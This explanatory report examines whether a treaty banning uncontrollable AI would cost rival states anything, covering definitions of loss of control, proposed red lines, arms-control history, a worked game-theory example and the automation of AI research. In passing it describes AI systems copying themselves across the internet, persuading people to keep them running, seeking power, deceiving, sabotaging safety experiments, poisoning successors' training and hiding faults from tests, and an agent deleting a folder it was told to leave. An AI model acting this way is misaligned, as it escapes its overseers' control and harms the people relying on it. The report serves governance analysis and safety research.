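# What a ban on uncontrollable AI would cost states that prize the same capabilities

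## What would a ban on uncontrollable AI forbid, and why is it said to cost nothing?

A ban on uncontrollable AI is a proposed agreement among states not to build or run artificial intelligence systems that their operators cannot reliably correct, contain or stop. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the underlying worry in the early decades of computing. That worry has reached diplomats because companies now build agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction, and because engineers already rely on agents to build the next generation of AI.

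No treaty yet bans uncontrollable AI. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models), shared methods of verifying their risks and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews's *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop a framework within a year. Campaigners think that rival powers could already agree on outright prohibitions. They argue that no government wants to lose control of its own machines, so each should give up nothing by promising not to. Whether that is true depends on exactly what the promise would forbid.

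### What counts as losing control

Researchers broadly agree on what loss of control means but differ on the threshold for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar definition, which covers both people passively ceding control and a system actively undermining the measures that restrain it. Proposals for a ban deal mostly with the active kind.

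*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. A September 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition. Read literally, it covers any AI system that acts contrary to its instructions or outside the scope its designers intended. A coding agent that deletes a folder its user told it to leave alone would qualify under the bill, even if the user switched it off a minute later, but would fall far short of the expert review's definition.

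Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared many such definitions for the research organisation Apollo Research and found no consensus, including on whether the loss of control must be permanent. They propose grading events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A "deviation" does limited harm, and operators contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. States drafting a treaty would have to choose which grades to ban. A ban on only the strict kind would be unenforceable once broken, because nobody could enforce anything after such an event, while a ban that included deviations would cover faults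 that turn up in ordinary products.

A ban on uncontrollable AI must also specify whose control it means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that in the same situation one group can be in control while another has lost it. This is normal between rival states. A weapon that obeys Beijing perfectly may leave Washington with very little control over events, but a ban on uncontrollable AI would not cover it. For a treaty, then, the control that matters is the operators', and they lose it when an AI system acts against their intentions and they cannot reliably correct, contain or stop it.

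### Outcome, property or capability

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people lose control of an AI system only when several conditions hold together. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. A ban can forbid the loss of control itself or one of the conditions that lead to it.

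Finally, a ban could forbid the **outcome**, with each state promising not to lose control of its AI. No state plans to lose control, and the promise leaves each one free to develop and use AI as it likes. Inspectors could establish a breach only after a state had lost control.

A ban can instead name a **property** of the system, for example that nobody can shut it down. A system with that property breaches the ban before it causes any harm, and a developer can test for it by trying to shut the system down. A state would have to repair or give up any system that failed the test, though it would presumably want to know about the fault anyway.

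The ban can instead name a **capability**, such as a system's ability to improve itself. The expert review lists seven capabilities that bear on loss of control, including deception, evasion of oversight and autonomous replication. The first on the list is "agentic capabilities": acting autonomously, carrying out plans, delegating tasks and using a wide variety of tools. Developers are working hard on these because they make an agent useful. And because capability is only one of the conditions for loss of control, such a ban also forbids systems that would never have escaped anyone's control.

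### Red lines on uses and on behaviours

Campaigners call this kind of ban a red line. A red line prohibits a specified AI use, behaviour or capability whatever the expected benefit, whereas ordinary regulation weighs benefits against risks case by case.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight co-authors mainly distinguish between red lines on *uses* and red lines on *behaviours*. A line on uses limits what people may do with AI. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, restricts its use for video surveillance, and penalties typically follow a violation. A line on behaviours sets out what an AI system must never do, whether or not a human asked for it. For example, an agent must not spy through webcams, even if this would help it with a legitimate request. Regulators can enforce such a line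 before release, through design requirements, licences or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting).

The words "whether or not a human asked for it" matter a good deal between states because they extend the ban to actions a government orders. One of the possible behavioural rules that Russell and his co-authors discuss would forbid AI systems from breaking into computers. An intelligence service that sent an agent into a rival's network would break that rule, as would an agent that had escaped its operators' control. The group leaves possible room for authorised military use in physical attacks on humans but mentions no such exception for hacking.

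The group says a good red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross and the same everywhere. It adds that compliance should be hard and take much more than a simple filter on the system's outputs, because otherwise the line would not advance safety engineering. This is in tension with the claim that a ban costs nothing, although a burden on engineers need not reduce a state's power.

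In practice, the debate has focused more on capabilities. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the usual demand is that developers show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous capability.

### What the main proposals contain

The proposed duty to shut down AI systems dates back at least to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which hundreds of experts supported. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists first drew up a joint list of red lines on catastrophic risk at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brought together scientists from around the world, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI.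 On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but this did not commit their government to anything.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines: self-copying and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and deception. Three of them concern what a system is "able to" do, so they cover a system that has the ability even if it has never used it. The line on self-improvement covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities as well as changes to the system itself. It exempts actions taken with explicit human approval and assistance, and how much it forbids depends heavily on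 how one reads that exemption.

The scientists also outlined how this could be enforced. Governments would register AI models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines.

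The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. This short appeal urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, but it does not specify any red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted this at the launch, and noted that many of the more than 200 signatories had signed a more specific statement the year before. The signatories included senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the companies' chief executives.

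The campaign gives specific examples only in the FAQ on its website, where it says that it endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have already agreed to keep in human hands. Others concern behaviours, though several of the lines the campaign lists as behaviours actually name a capability or a property.

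| Subject | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Examples in the FAQ of the Global Call |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and self-improvement | No system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | No system capable of replicating or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation |
| Cyberattack | No system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | No uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure |
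| Shutdown | No separate line | No system that people cannot terminate at once if they lose meaningful control of it |
| Power-seeking | No actions that unduly increase the system's power and influence | No separate example |
| Autonomous weapons | No separate line | No weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability |

### Why a ban is supposed to be cheap

The argument is that an uncontrollable AI, by definition, acts against its operators' intentions and cannot be stopped by them, so it is of no use to them as a weapon or as a workforce. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A state that built it first might hope to dominate all the others, they write, but if the system escapes control "it might itself become the hierarch".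 In that case, the state would gain nothing from winning the race.

This premise is very hard to dispute when it concerns actual loss of control, but it is weaker when it concerns the *risk* of loss. A government may knowingly run a system that has a small chance of escaping if the expected gain is large and a rival is close behind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that even a five per cent probability of the worst case should make the matter a national security priority, but a government that feared defeat might accept that risk.

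The next premise is that an escaped system would not stay on the territory of the state that built it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. If so, an accident in either the United States or China would endanger the other, and each has a reason to sign the treaty and to want the other to sign. The treaty would be worth having only if this premise is true.

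The argument that a ban costs nothing holds only for governments that believe in the danger, and experts disagree widely about it. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it supports continued monitoring. Officials who share the second view would gain little from a rival's promise. They would think that a ban on the outcome requires no sacrifice but achieves nothing, and that a ban on a capability takes away something useful without making them safer.

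The campaign concludes from these premises that every state can sign without giving up an advantage over the others. The Global Call's FAQ describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", since even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders. The campaign points to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, which states negotiated during the Cold War, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. The chemical weapons example is weak evidence that a ban would require no sacrifice, because those states gave up weapons that they had paid for and kept ready.

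One can defend a ban without claiming that states would lose nothing by it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to answer critics who say that each state will always do better by racing on. The model shows that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest under certain conditions, and this becomes more likely as states come to see losing control as more harmful. In that argument, states give something up because they fear the alternative more. The campaign goes further and implies that they would give up almost nothing.

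Critics object that the premises concern loss of control, while the lists consist largely of capabilities, several of which states are deliberately pursuing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches competent humans at most mental tasks. AI that improves AI is an obvious way to get there. Stix and colleagues expect growing strategic incentives to use highly capable systems in defence. Governments have not agreed on a binding limit on autonomous weapons, which the campaign includes among its examples. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the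 United States of blocking stronger language. Both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons.

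## When does a prohibition cost a state nothing, and what does coupling change?

Part of the disagreement between campaigners and their critics comes from the word "costless", which can mean three different things.

A prohibition can cost a state nothing in the sense that the state gives up nothing it wanted. The United States, for example, renounced its biological weapons research after concluding that the weapons had limited military use, according to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) in *The Killer Robots Are Here*. A ban on something a state would not do anyway is a costless prohibition in the strict sense, whereas a binding line forbids something that at least one party would otherwise do.

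"Costless" can also mean that a state gives up something it wanted but gains on balance because its rivals give it up too. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a main motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to avoid an expensive race in warships. The signatories wanted warships, but they accepted limits because an unlimited race looked worse.

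Saying that a prohibition costs a state nothing can also mean that the state would comply without enforcement. Scharre and Lamberth note that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement.

A state that loses nothing by keeping a promise has no reason to break it. But a state that benefits from a treaty overall may gain more by secretly breaking it while the others comply, so even a treaty that benefits every member can need inspectors.

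The usual argument for a ban mixes these meanings. It starts from the fact that no government wants to lose control of its own machines, which makes a ban on that outcome costless in the strict sense. The next step is that states share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, but this shows only that they might gain on balance. The conclusion that rivals can agree now assumes that a shared interest is enough to make each of them keep its word. A ban that no state was tempted to break would need little of the robust enforcement that the Global Call proposes, though nervous governments might still want reassurance.

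### What makes states willing to give up a weapon

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds or fails depending on how desirable and feasible it is. Feasibility depends on whether the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, whether states can comply and check on each other, and how many of them must take part. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against its "horribleness", by which they mean whether it is inhumane, indiscriminate or disruptive to the political or social order. Each state weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to its enemies.

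Whether states give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, which are uniquely effective.

Crootof reaches a similar conclusion using cases that range from the crossbow to the blinding laser. Most of the failed bans were on weapons that were extremely effective and did something no other weapon could do at the time. States gave up permanently blinding lasers fairly easily because they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

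Chemical weapons are the main exception, since they do work. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Scharre and Lamberth think most states hold back because of the suffering gas causes and because they expect their enemies to respond in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it.

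Fear of reprisal also explains much of the compliance that seems to need no enforcement. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, cites James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Under a ban on an AI capability, the natural reprisal would be for the other state to restart its own programme, which deters cheating only if that state notices the cheating in time.

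Uncontrollable AI has something in common with indiscriminate weapons. As Crootof explains, the law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can control, and such weapons threaten the user's own troops as well as nearby civilians. This argument is close to the campaigners' point, but it has not settled earlier disputes. When campaigners called landmines indiscriminate, the United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not. A government could similarly defend its AI by arguing that it can be switched off.

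A ban can also become a greater sacrifice after states have signed it. Crootof notes that states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but far less willing to ban aerial bombing once they had aeroplanes. Likewise, an AI capability that looks marginal when diplomats draft a treaty could become central to a state's power a few years later.

### The promise on nuclear launch

The limit on AI that comes closest to costing the United States and China nothing concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended the statement as an important step on AI safety and told reporters that the two governments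 had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the two leaders agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered handing over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, the most important choice a political leader could face. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch.

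According to the commentary, armed forces also have little military reason to automate the decision. They want AI to find moving targets quickly and strike them repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none that involved using AI in nuclear decisions.

If the commentary is right, the promise changed nobody's plans, but it may still have been worth making. Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control agreements often build on earlier ones, so an easy promise might make a harder one possible.

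A year later, the UN General Assembly sought a broader restriction. In Resolution 80/23, it demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. These systems also gather warnings, plan operations and pass on orders, so the resolution covered much more than the decision to launch.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, points out that none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Six voted against, including the United States and Russia, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for these systems, and China gave similar reasons. Russia thought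 the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

Support probably vanished partly because the restriction affected a useful capability, but the American position on AI rules in general had also hardened. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a broader UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and voted against a similar one in 2025. The United States said that the broader text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Its vote on nuclear command may therefore reflect a dislike of outside rules as well as the value it places on AI in nuclear command.

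### Two states and one dangerous capability

A small worked example shows how the meanings of "costless" come apart. Its numbers are invented.

Two rival states each decide whether to keep automated AI research, meaning AI systems that design, train and test other AI systems with less and less human involvement. If only one state keeps it, that state gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 10. If both keep it, neither has a lead. Each state that keeps it also gains 3 in economic benefits.

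Each keeper adds an independent chance *p* of losing control of a system. One such accident costs both states 100, whoever caused it, and a second would add no further cost. With one keeper, the chance of an accident is *p*. With two, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². The expected results for a state are therefore:

- 0 if both states abstain;
- 13 − 100*p* if it alone keeps the research;
- −10 − 100*p* if it alone abstains;
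- 3 − 100(2*p* − *p*²) if both keep the research.

| Chance of an accident per keeper | Both keep it | This state alone keeps it | This state alone abstains | Both abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 12 | −11 | 0 |
| 5% | −6.8 | 8 | −15 | 0 |
| 14% | −23.0 | −1 | −24 | 0 |
| 30% | −48 | −17 | −40 | 0 |

A joint ban helps both states only if both would have a negative payoff if they kept the research, which happens once *p* exceeds 1 − √0.97, or about 1.5 per cent. Below that, a ban leaves both worse off because the economic benefit they lose outweighs the danger it removes.

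When *p* is between 1.5 and 13 per cent, a joint ban makes both states better off, but each does better still by cheating. At 5 per cent, each state expects −6.8 without a ban, 0 with one, and 8 if it secretly carries on while its rival complies. The ban therefore imposes no net loss on either state, yet neither would comply without enforcement. Above 13 per cent, cheating is no longer worthwhile because the expected loss of 100*p* exceeds the gain of 13 from being the only state to keep the capability.

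When *p* is between 13 and about 15.4 per cent, a state does best by making the same choice it expects its rival to make. If the rival carries on, a state that also carries on is 13 better off before counting accidents, since it earns 3 and avoids a loss of 10. It adds only *p*(1 − *p*) to the chance of an accident, because the rival may cause one anyway. The extra expected loss, 100*p*(1 − *p*), stays below 13 until *p* reaches about 15.4 per cent. A treaty could work in this range without penalties, provided that each side believed the other would comply.

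Between 15.4 and about 85 per cent, each state does better by abstaining, whatever its rival does. A ban in this range requires no sacrifice, because both states would abstain anyway. Above about 85 per cent, a rival that carries on is so likely to cause the accident that joining it adds little danger, so a state's best choice again depends on what its rival does.

Each state's willingness to sign a treaty depends on what it believes *p* to be, whatever its true value. Suppose one government believes that *p* is 1 per cent and the other that it is 20 per cent. The worried government abstains even if its rival carries on, because it expects −30 from abstaining and −33 from joining in. The confident government expects 12 from being the only one to carry on, so it has no reason to sign a treaty that would give it 0. The worried government would benefit a great deal from the confident one's signature,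 but it has already given up the research that it could have offered to stop in exchange.

The example lets each state choose only once, but in reality a state that cheated might face a reprisal. If the 5 per cent results recurred every year and the rival restarted its programme after one year, the cheating state would gain 8 in the first year and lose 6.8 in each later one, so its losses would soon exceed its gain. That reasoning fails if a year's lead settles the contest. According to AI Frontiers, governments fear that a rival who pulled ahead in AI might stay ahead permanently. The example also leaves out the cost of inspection and the possibility that racing makes accidents more likely.

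### When the danger grows with the capability

The chance of an accident probably depends on what a system can do. Coupling is the degree to which the same capability raises both a state's power and the risk of loss of control, so that limiting the risk means giving up some of the power.

Suppose each state can now choose partial automation of its AI research, which brings half of every gain and carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident. Full automation brings the whole gain but carries a 10 per cent chance. Moving from partial to full automation adds 6.5 to a state's gains whatever its rival does, but it also adds between 7.2 and 8 to the state's expected losses, depending on the rival's choice. Each state therefore stops at partial automation of its own accord. It will not return to no automation, because partial automation adds 6.5 to its gains and at most 2 to its expected losses.

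Both states would then lose nothing from a ban on full automation, but it would change nothing, because both would carry on with partial automation. Each would expect a payoff of about −2.5. Banning partial automation too would raise that to 0 for both, but each would be tempted to break the wider ban.

Crootof describes a similar trade-off for autonomous weapons. If a treaty defines autonomy so narrowly that it excludes current and planned weapons, more states will sign, but they will keep most of what campaigners wanted to ban. If the definition covers those weapons, states will be very unlikely to ratify the treaty.

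How much power a state must give up to be safe depends on where the danger comes from. Under strong coupling, the danger comes from the capability itself. For instance, even a patient and careful developer may lose control of a system that designs its own successors if people can no longer follow its work. The state can remove the danger only by stopping short of the capability, so it loses whatever the capability would have brought.

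Under weak coupling, the hazard comes from haste or poor safeguards, so a state can have most of the power at much less risk. Suppose careful work cuts the chance that full automation causes an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If both states took that care, each would expect a payoff of 1, before subtracting the burden of the care itself. A joint ban on the capability would give them 0, so a treaty would do better to forbid carelessness.

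Even a rule on safeguards may require states to give something up. Careful work reduces a state's expected losses by between 8.1 and 9, depending on what its rival does. If the losses from delay are below 8.1, each state will take care without a treaty. If they are above 9, because a slow state falls behind, each will be tempted to cut corners, and the rule will constrain them. Weak coupling reduces what states give up under an agreement, but competition can still tempt them to cheat.

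### Can states separate military AI from the economy?

One objection is that a ban on military AI would be far too expensive because it would have to cover the civilian economy too. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper on why rivals fail to cooperate, calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable". Both rely on the same models, training methods and hardware. Dasdan argues that civilian and military nuclear programmes are easier to separate because power stations use low-enriched uranium, while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can measure the difference.

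According to AI Frontiers, the great majority of military AI applications are in support roles such as medicine and logistics, which usually have civilian parallels. A government could hardly ban its army from using a model to plan deliveries while letting supermarkets use the same model.

Particular uses are easier to separate from the underlying technology. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict submarines, military aircraft and poison gas without restricting the engines and chemistry behind them. Some of these attempts failed, but Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failures to how the weapons were used in war. The restrictions did not need limits on civilian technology. Dasdan describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies in different "deployment contexts", and a treaty can regulate the context. The promise on nuclear launch does this, and it required no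 company to give up a product.

A ban on automated AI research is different because it prohibits a capability. A system that escaped from a company's laboratory would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a military laboratory, so an exemption for civilian work would defeat the ban's purpose. Dasdan's claim is persuasive here because the ban would take away the economic benefit along with the military one.

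In the two-state example with no economic benefit, a joint ban would help both states at any level of risk, and neither would gain by cheating once *p* passed 10 per cent. An economic benefit of 3 raises these thresholds only modestly, to 1.5 and 13 per cent. If the benefit were 20, a joint ban would help only above about 10.6 per cent, and each state would gain by cheating until *p* reached 30 per cent. Neither would abstain while its rival carried on, whatever the risk. Inseparability could therefore be a minor obstacle to a ban or nearly rule one out, depending on how large the economic benefit is compared with the damage from an accident.

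As evidence, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite long international discussion of weapons governance. This shows how quickly states at war adopt a useful weapon, but it is a poor test of a ban on uncontrollable AI, because most of these drones have human pilots and a drone that fails does not threaten both countries with catastrophe. In the example's terms, *p* is close to zero, and we would expect each side to carry on.

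Dasdan also argues that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rivals do, but elsewhere says that even the winner should expect to lose, because it would probably deploy an unsafe system. A government that believed this would prefer to hold back as long as its rivals did, so racing could not be its best choice in every case. Dasdan partly recognises the problem, and concedes that two assumptions lie behind the claim that everyone would be better off with restraint: that the danger outweighs the prize, and that decision-makers take the danger into account. Dasdan considers the second assumption weaker, because leaders may see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and a catastrophe as something that might happen later.

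## Why would states want AI that does AI research, and how does it threaten control?

Automated AI research differs from the other capabilities that campaigners want to ban because it can speed up the development of all of them. A state whose AI improves faster will soon have better AI for hacking, intelligence and weapons design, but the people who have to keep that AI under control will have less time to examine each version.

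### How the research loop works

AI researchers improve a model by repeating a cycle. They propose a change, such as a new training method, and write the code for it. They train a model with the change and check it for unsafe behaviour as well as better performance. Then they choose the next experiment. A failure at any step can hold up the whole cycle, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

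People give up a different kind of control with each part of AI research they hand over to AI. If AI writes the code, people can still read it, given enough time. If AI runs the training, they may not notice that a model has begun to cheat on its tasks. If AI evaluates the model, they have to trust one AI system's account of another. Once AI also proposes and chooses the experiments, people no longer decide what sort of system the work is leading to.

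The cycle becomes recursive when the model produced by one round carries out the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic said that nobody had reached that point and that it was not inevitable.

Such a loop could speed up or slow down. Suppose each generation of AI does research 30 per cent faster than the last, but the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work to find. Each generation then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.3, or about 92 per cent, as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. If we swap the percentages, each generation takes about 108 per cent as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, thinks full automation might only continue the current trend, because computing power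 could run short or research effort could bring diminishing returns.

### Why developers have a reason to remove the last people

The steps that people still carry out limit the speed of the whole cycle, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the cycle runs 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. The table uses an invented figure of 50 for *s*.

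| Share of the work that AI does 50 times faster | Speed of the whole cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
| 99% | 34 times |
| 100% | 50 times |

Moving from 90 to 99 per cent automation roughly quadruples the speed of research, so a developer gains most by removing the last few people, who are likely to be the ones choosing directions and checking results. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck because its engineers now produce so much more code. A company or state in a race will be tempted to relax this review, even though review helps it keep control.

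The formula leaves out computing power. Experiments need chips, so an AI system that thinks of a thousand experiments in an hour may still wait weeks to run them. Anthropic expects that in a fully automated laboratory, the supply of computing power and discoveries about how to use it more efficiently would determine how fast research advances.

### What a state gains from a faster loop

General-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model that did best on the company's research tests in April 2026, also found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project. An intelligence service could use the same skill to break into a rival's networks. IFP cites biology research in which existing models designed working viral genomes and outperformed virologists at solving laboratory problems. Anthropic expects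 the skills behind automated AI research to carry over to the rest of science.

Automated research could also turn a lead in chips into a lead in researchers. A state cannot quickly train another ten thousand scientists, but it can run more copies of a model that does their work. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that American models are about eight months ahead. That gap stays the same if both countries progress at the same rate. But if the American rate doubled while China's stayed the same, the American lead would grow by as much progress as the United States now makes in a year, for each year it kept that pace.

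That calculation assumes China cannot copy American work. But Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. IFP cites an industry estimate that countering it could add about seven months to the American lead. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would be worse, and IFP says AI companies cannot currently keep well-resourced states from stealing them. Whoever stole the weights of a model that could do AI research would get its ability to do research as well as its results, and could use it to help develop the next model.

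IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with measures against distillation, might extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. It wants the United States to use some of that time for safety, by moving computing power from automated research to security and to making models behave as intended. A government could also use the time to increase its lead, and a rival could not easily tell which it intended.

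### What the same speed costs in oversight

When AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences. It can also weaken people's oversight of the research. IFP treats these as separate routes to harm. Even a country whose laboratories kept perfect control of their models could suffer if new ways to attack software arrived faster than companies could repair it.

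Faster AI research leaves less time to inspect each model. Suppose evaluators need three months to examine a new model thoroughly. If developers produce a new generation every year, the evaluators finish nine months before the next one arrives. If developers produce one every two months, they will have used each model to build its successor before the evaluators finish examining it.

More generations also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous flaw that testing misses, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 4 per cent over two generations and about 18 per cent over ten. A state that builds ten generations in the time it once needed for two therefore takes on the larger risk, even if its testing is as good as before.

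AI that does AI research may also pass its flaws on to its successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that such systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of future models. Anthropic fears that, even without deliberate sabotage, today's rare faults could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors, until people lose control. No experiment has followed a flaw through a fully automated chain of successors, because no such chain exists yet.

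OpenAI answers that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

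This is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Safety research often lacks a reliable score, since a model that hides a fault may look the same in tests as one that has none. IFP notes that AI may improve much more at tasks with checkable answers than at messy ones. If so, automation will speed up the work of building stronger models more than the work of finding out whether they are safe.

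### How much of the work AI already does

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's measurements show a rapid change within about eighteen months.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | More than 80%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
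| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher who had taken a detour | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figure is a better measure of how much coding work engineers have handed over to AI than of progress.

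In the speed-up test, Anthropic gives each new model the same training code and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a fixed set of checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test compares models well because the task stays the same. But the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, so a 52-fold result does not mean that Anthropic trains its main models 52 times faster.

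The third test is the most relevant to whether AI could choose experiments. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. This selection of cases favours Claude, because the researcher had made a mistake in every one. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude has become better at noticing when research is going off course, but the test does not show that it can set a research direction itself.

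For the last measure, Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work in August, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a shared bias could affect the result.

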